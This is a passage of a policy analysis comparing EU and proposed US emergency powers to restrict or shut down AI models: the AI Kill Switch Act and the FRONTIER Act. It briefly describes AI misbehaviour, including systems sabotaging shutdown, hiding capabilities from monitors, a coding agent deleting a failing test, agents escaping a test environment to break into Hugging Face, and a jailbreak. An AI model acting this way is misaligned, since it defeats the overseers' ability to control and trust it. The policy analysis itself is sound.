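The table compares the EU's power with those in the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) and *FRONTIER Act* (2026), using the texts their sponsors published in July.

| | EU AI Act, Article 93 | AI Kill Switch Act | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models | General-purpose models on the EU market | Systems that took over $100 million of computing to develop, if the operator earned at least $500 million from them the year before | Models trained with more than 10^26 operations |
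| Trigger | Restriction or withdrawal is "necessary and appropriate" | A "covered incident" has occurred | An "imminent catastrophic risk" |
| Decision-maker | European Commission | Secretary of Homeland Security, after consulting Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence | Secretary of Commerce, after consulting a new Under Secretary for AI Security |
| Reasons | Exact grounds, to the provider | A report to Congress | A preliminary basis at first, then a written finding |
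| Time limit | None | None | 45 days, then renewable periods of 90 days |
| Review | A hearing, then the EU courts | A petition to the Secretary within 48 hours; a federal appeals court | A hearing; a federal court once the order is final |
| Maximum penalty | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $20 million a day | $10 million a day; ten years in prison for wilful violations |

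The European trigger is the loosest, so the provider's protection comes mainly from procedure. Article 94 gives providers the procedural rights in the EU's market surveillance regulation. The Commission must normally give the provider at least ten working days to respond before acting. In an urgent case, it can act first and hear the provider as soon as possible afterwards. The provider can ask the EU courts to annul the measure, which stays in force unless a judge suspends it.

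The AI Kill Switch Act requires companies to maintain the technical ability to cut off an account, a group of users or a whole system. They must also report a covered incident to Homeland Security within 15 days. An incident is covered if a system's unintended conduct kills at least ten people or causes $100 million in damage. It is also covered, even without victims, if a system sabotages a lawful shutdown instruction, hides a capability from a monitor, or pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend.

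The clause on unintended goals is so broad that it arguably covers a programming agent that deletes a failing test when its user wanted it to repair the code. The Secretary's order must be "proportionate", but the bill sets no expiry date and does not expressly require the Secretary to give the company reasons. If the Secretary does not answer a company's petition within five days, the petition counts as refused. The company can challenge the order in the D.C. Circuit within 60 days of the order.

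The FRONTIER Act has a narrower trigger and a more detailed procedure. Its minimum of deaths or damage for a catastrophic risk is the same as in the state laws, but the risk must also be present or impending. The Secretary can issue a provisional order on a preliminary view of the facts. To replace it with a final order, the Secretary must give the factual basis and main reasons in writing. Every order must state the conditions for ending it, and the Secretary must lift it once they are met.

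The bill is also meant to give the Secretary information before an emergency. Developers would have to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, or within 24 hours to law enforcement if there is an imminent risk to life. Unlike the state laws, the bill counts the theft of model weights or a loss of control as a critical safety incident even if nobody is hurt. Developers with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years would need an annual audit. The very largest would also have to hire a government-licensed verifier to judge, at least every six months, whether their safeguards are adequate, which the Illinois audits do not determine. A verifier that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have to refer it to the Secretary within 72 hours.

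Daily penalties deter less than they seem to. A developer with $40 billion in annual revenue takes in about $110 million a day, so it could pay $10 million a day and keep selling its model. The threat of prison would probably matter more to its managers. The FRONTIER Act also lets the Attorney General ask a court to enforce an order directly.

### The June directive under each design

Suppose that all three laws had been fully in force on 12 June, when Lutnick barred foreigners from two Anthropic models because of a jailbreak, and that both models had met each law's size test.

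The European Commission could have taken the models off the EU market that evening if it considered the case urgent, but it would have had to tell Anthropic the exact grounds. If the case was not urgent, the company would have had ten working days to respond, from Friday 12 June to 26 June. Anthropic could also have offered better safeguards, and the Commission could have made that offer binding. The real dispute also ended after the company added safeguards, but there was no published decision that other developers could learn from.

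The AI Kill Switch Act would probably have given Homeland Security no power in this case, because the bill requires an incident that has already "occurred" and the evidence was a demonstration that someone could get past the safeguards. A press release from Rep. Lieu's office, *Reps Lieu and Moran introduce bill to require kill switch* (2026), describes the power more broadly than the bill's text does, as one over systems that "can cause catastrophic harm". The bill also leaves other federal powers unchanged, so Lutnick could still have sent the same letter under export control law.

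Under the FRONTIER Act, Lutnick could have issued a provisional order the same evening. He would have had to explain in writing why there was no time to give Anthropic notice and a chance to fix the problem. He would also have had to describe any correction that would remove the risk. If the company had asked on 13 June for a hearing and for the order's withdrawal, the latest date for each step would have been as shown in this timetable.

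| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 12 June | The order takes effect |
| 15 June | Congress receives the order and its preliminary basis |
| 27 June | The Secretary answers the request to withdraw the order |
| 13 July | The Secretary decides the case after the hearing |
| 20 July | The order lapses unless a final order has replaced it |

Lutnick lifted the actual controls on 30 June. Under the bill, Anthropic would by then have had reasons and an answer to its request, but possibly no decision after a hearing. It would have had almost no access to a court, because the bill bars review of provisional orders except for claims that the statute, or the Secretary's authority under it, is unconstitutional. That exception does not clearly cover a claim that a particular order punished a company for its speech, the kind of argument that helped Anthropic defeat the Pentagon in California. Courts are reluctant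 to read a law as barring such claims entirely, but Anthropic might have spent the 18 days arguing over whether the bill did so.

The order would also have needed a better factual basis. If the jailbreak produced something close to a working cyber weapon, as the government's defenders say, it might have met the definition of catastrophic risk. The few minor vulnerabilities that Anthropic described would not have met it. Lutnick could still have limited the order to foreigners, since the bill allows restrictions on "categories of persons", but he would have had to connect that restriction to the risk.

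The bill's exclusivity clause may be its most valuable protection for developers. No federal official, "including the President", could use any other power to restrict a frontier model on the ground of imminent catastrophic risk. An action that broke this rule would be unenforceable, and the developer could sue. However, Lutnick's letter cited laws on foreign military intelligence and emerging technologies. A later Secretary could rely on those grounds again, or cite a less than catastrophic danger, and argue that the clause did not apply. A high threshold for emergency orders therefore leaves more situations in which officials could use the older powers.

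### Cases the bills would miss

Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) questions whether the AI Kill Switch Act would cover the Hugging Face break-in, even though the bill's sponsors introduced it two days after OpenAI disclosed its part in the attack. The bill excludes incidents during "red-teaming or other structured testing", and the attack began in a test. Homeland Security could reply that the bill defines red-teaming as testing in a controlled environment, which the agents had left. But the bill does not define "other structured testing", so OpenAI would also have a good argument that the exclusion applies. Either way, the bill would not cover the internal model that did most of the damage, because OpenAI did not offer it to anyone.

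The revenue test may create another gap. The law would cover only operators that earned $500 million from "such technology" in the previous calendar year. If the phrase refers to a single system, a new model would fall outside the law during its first months on sale, when its dangers are least familiar. The sponsors more likely meant the operator's income from all its large systems. Homeland Security could clarify this, because the bill requires it to update the definitions by rule every year.

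The FRONTIER Act fits the Hugging Face facts much better because its emergency power covers development and internal use. The bill does not define "loss of control", but if the term includes the takeover of an internal service that OpenAI discovered on 5 July, a report would have been due by 8 July, three days before the agents entered Hugging Face's systems. Suhas Subramanyam, a Democratic cosponsor, wants to go further by adding language on containing models (Kelley, 2026, *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act*).

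Both bills could miss models that are trained efficiently. Officials could raise the FRONTIER Act's threshold of 10^26 operations by regulation but could not lower it. The AI Kill Switch Act uses a cost test, which would allow more computing below its $100 million limit as prices fell. Suppose a chip that performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second costs $2 an hour to rent. Then $100 million pays for 50 million hours, or about 7 × 10^25 operations. If the price halved, a developer could use twice as much computing and stay below the limit.

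Neither power would be effective once a model's weights had been openly released. A FRONTIER Act order would apply to models that the developer later derived from the restricted one, and to people who knowingly helped the developer evade the order. It would not apply to a stranger who had already downloaded the weights and was acting alone. The Secretary could stop publication, but only if somebody had recognised the danger beforehand.

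### Guardrails and the objection to licensing

The FRONTIER Act provides the disclosure and court review that the Center for American Progress has asked for, though they often come late. The Secretary must publish final orders and any decision to lift an order, but not a provisional order while it is in force. For a final order, a judge can review whether the Secretary acted arbitrarily or broke the law, and the court must set a schedule within ten days of the lawsuit.

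The technical assessment requirement is meant to promote openness, but it might discourage the Secretary from publishing his methods. Before making a finding, he must prepare an assessment using any relevant methods he has published, but he can skip the assessment if he has published none. Congress could remove this disincentive by requiring him to publish methods by a fixed date.

Congress could also reserve a right to override an order. Under the FRONTIER Act, congressional committees would receive each order within three days, but the bill gives Congress no vote. A right to cancel orders would be limited, because the president could veto the cancellation. In 2019 Congress voted to end the emergency that Trump had declared at the Mexican border, but he vetoed the resolution and the House fell short of the two-thirds majority needed to override the veto. An order that expired unless Congress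 approved it would be a stronger check. The FRONTIER Act partly does this by limiting orders to 90 days, but the Secretary can renew an order any number of times by making a new finding.

Some officials wanted to go further than emergency powers. Kevin Hassett, the director of the National Economic Council, proposed that developers prove a model safe before release, as drug companies must for a new medicine. Leicht and Phillips-Robins reply that this requirement could stifle innovation and weaken American companies against Chinese competitors. They add that controls on release do not address dangers inside the company, and that a process without known standards may reward good relations with the government more than safety.

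Under licensing, an understaffed agency can block a model by failing to answer an application. An emergency power largely avoids this problem, because a developer may release a model unless the government intervenes. The FRONTIER Act would require large developers to register, much as New York does, but it gives officials no power to reject a registration on safety grounds. De facto licensing could still emerge, because a cautious company might ask the Commerce Department for informal approval rather than risk an order on launch day, and the exclusivity clause would not stop it from asking.

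### From a federal ceiling to a floor

Both bills were still pending in the House in early December 2026. The AI Kill Switch Act was before the Homeland Security Committee. The House had sent the FRONTIER Act to the Energy and Commerce and Science committees, according to *US HB9925* (LegiScan, 2026). In September, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported that the FRONTIER Act's Republican sponsor, Jay Obernolte, hoped for a hearing in November and a floor vote in December. Ted Lieu, the Democratic sponsor of the AI Kill Switch Act, also wants a vote before this Congress ends on 3 January. After that, both bills would lapse and their sponsors would have to reintroduce them.

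Preemption of state laws has been more contentious than the emergency power. The FRONTIER Act grew out of a draft that Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan published in June. Brad Carson, head of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, told Roll Call (2026) that the draft turned a floor for state laws into "a federal ceiling". The narrower July bill would bar "new substantive obligations" on developers in only three areas: transparency about catastrophic risk, outside audits and incident reporting. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Trahan's office lists the frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois as the targets of this preemption. In a statement published by Capitol Releases, Nat Purser of AVERI, a group that works on AI auditing, welcomed the narrower preemption but still wanted changes.

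On 19 November Trahan published a plan to make the bill a minimum standard for state laws instead of a limit on them. States could keep laws that protect people more than the federal one, which would override only weaker laws. By the end of the month she had not released the new text. Broadband Breakfast asks who would decide which law is "more protective". California's 15-day deadline is easy to judge, because it is weaker than the bill's 72 hours. The comparison is harder if a state has a stricter audit but a smaller fine, because a court would have to choose whether to compare the laws clause by clause or as a whole.

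A floor would also disappoint the technology companies that want a single national standard, and the bill could lose its Republican author. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) summarises a Politico report that Obernolte has not accepted the changes and that Trahan may go ahead without him. The new version would also add disclosure and audit duties for AI systems that help to build their successors.

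### What the new Congress changes

Democrats will control both chambers from January, with at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. This makes a federal limit on how strict state laws can be much less likely. Lieu, who has joined the House Democratic leadership, has said he would reject such a limit and is drafting a testing and audit bill that would set minimum federal requirements.

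Congress has become more likely to vote on a statutory power to stop models. Nathaniel Moran, the Republican who introduced the AI Kill Switch Act with Lieu, will help lead a new House caucus on AI safety with more than two dozen members. Lau and colleagues also report that Leadership Now Project, a group of business leaders, has called for government authority to halt the deployment of catastrophically risky models. But the two bills will compete with several others. Crowell & Moring describe one, from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, that would pause advanced AI development until a new federal agency exists. Some incoming committee chairs are also lobbying against a special House panel on AI to protect their own committees' powers.

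Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate to overcome a filibuster, so Democrats would need at least four Republicans. To override a veto, they would need 11 Republican senators and about 31 House Republicans. President Trump might accept a shutdown power like Lieu's, because it would add to his officials' powers. He has less reason to sign the FRONTIER Act, because its exclusivity clause would remove some of the discretion his administration used in June.
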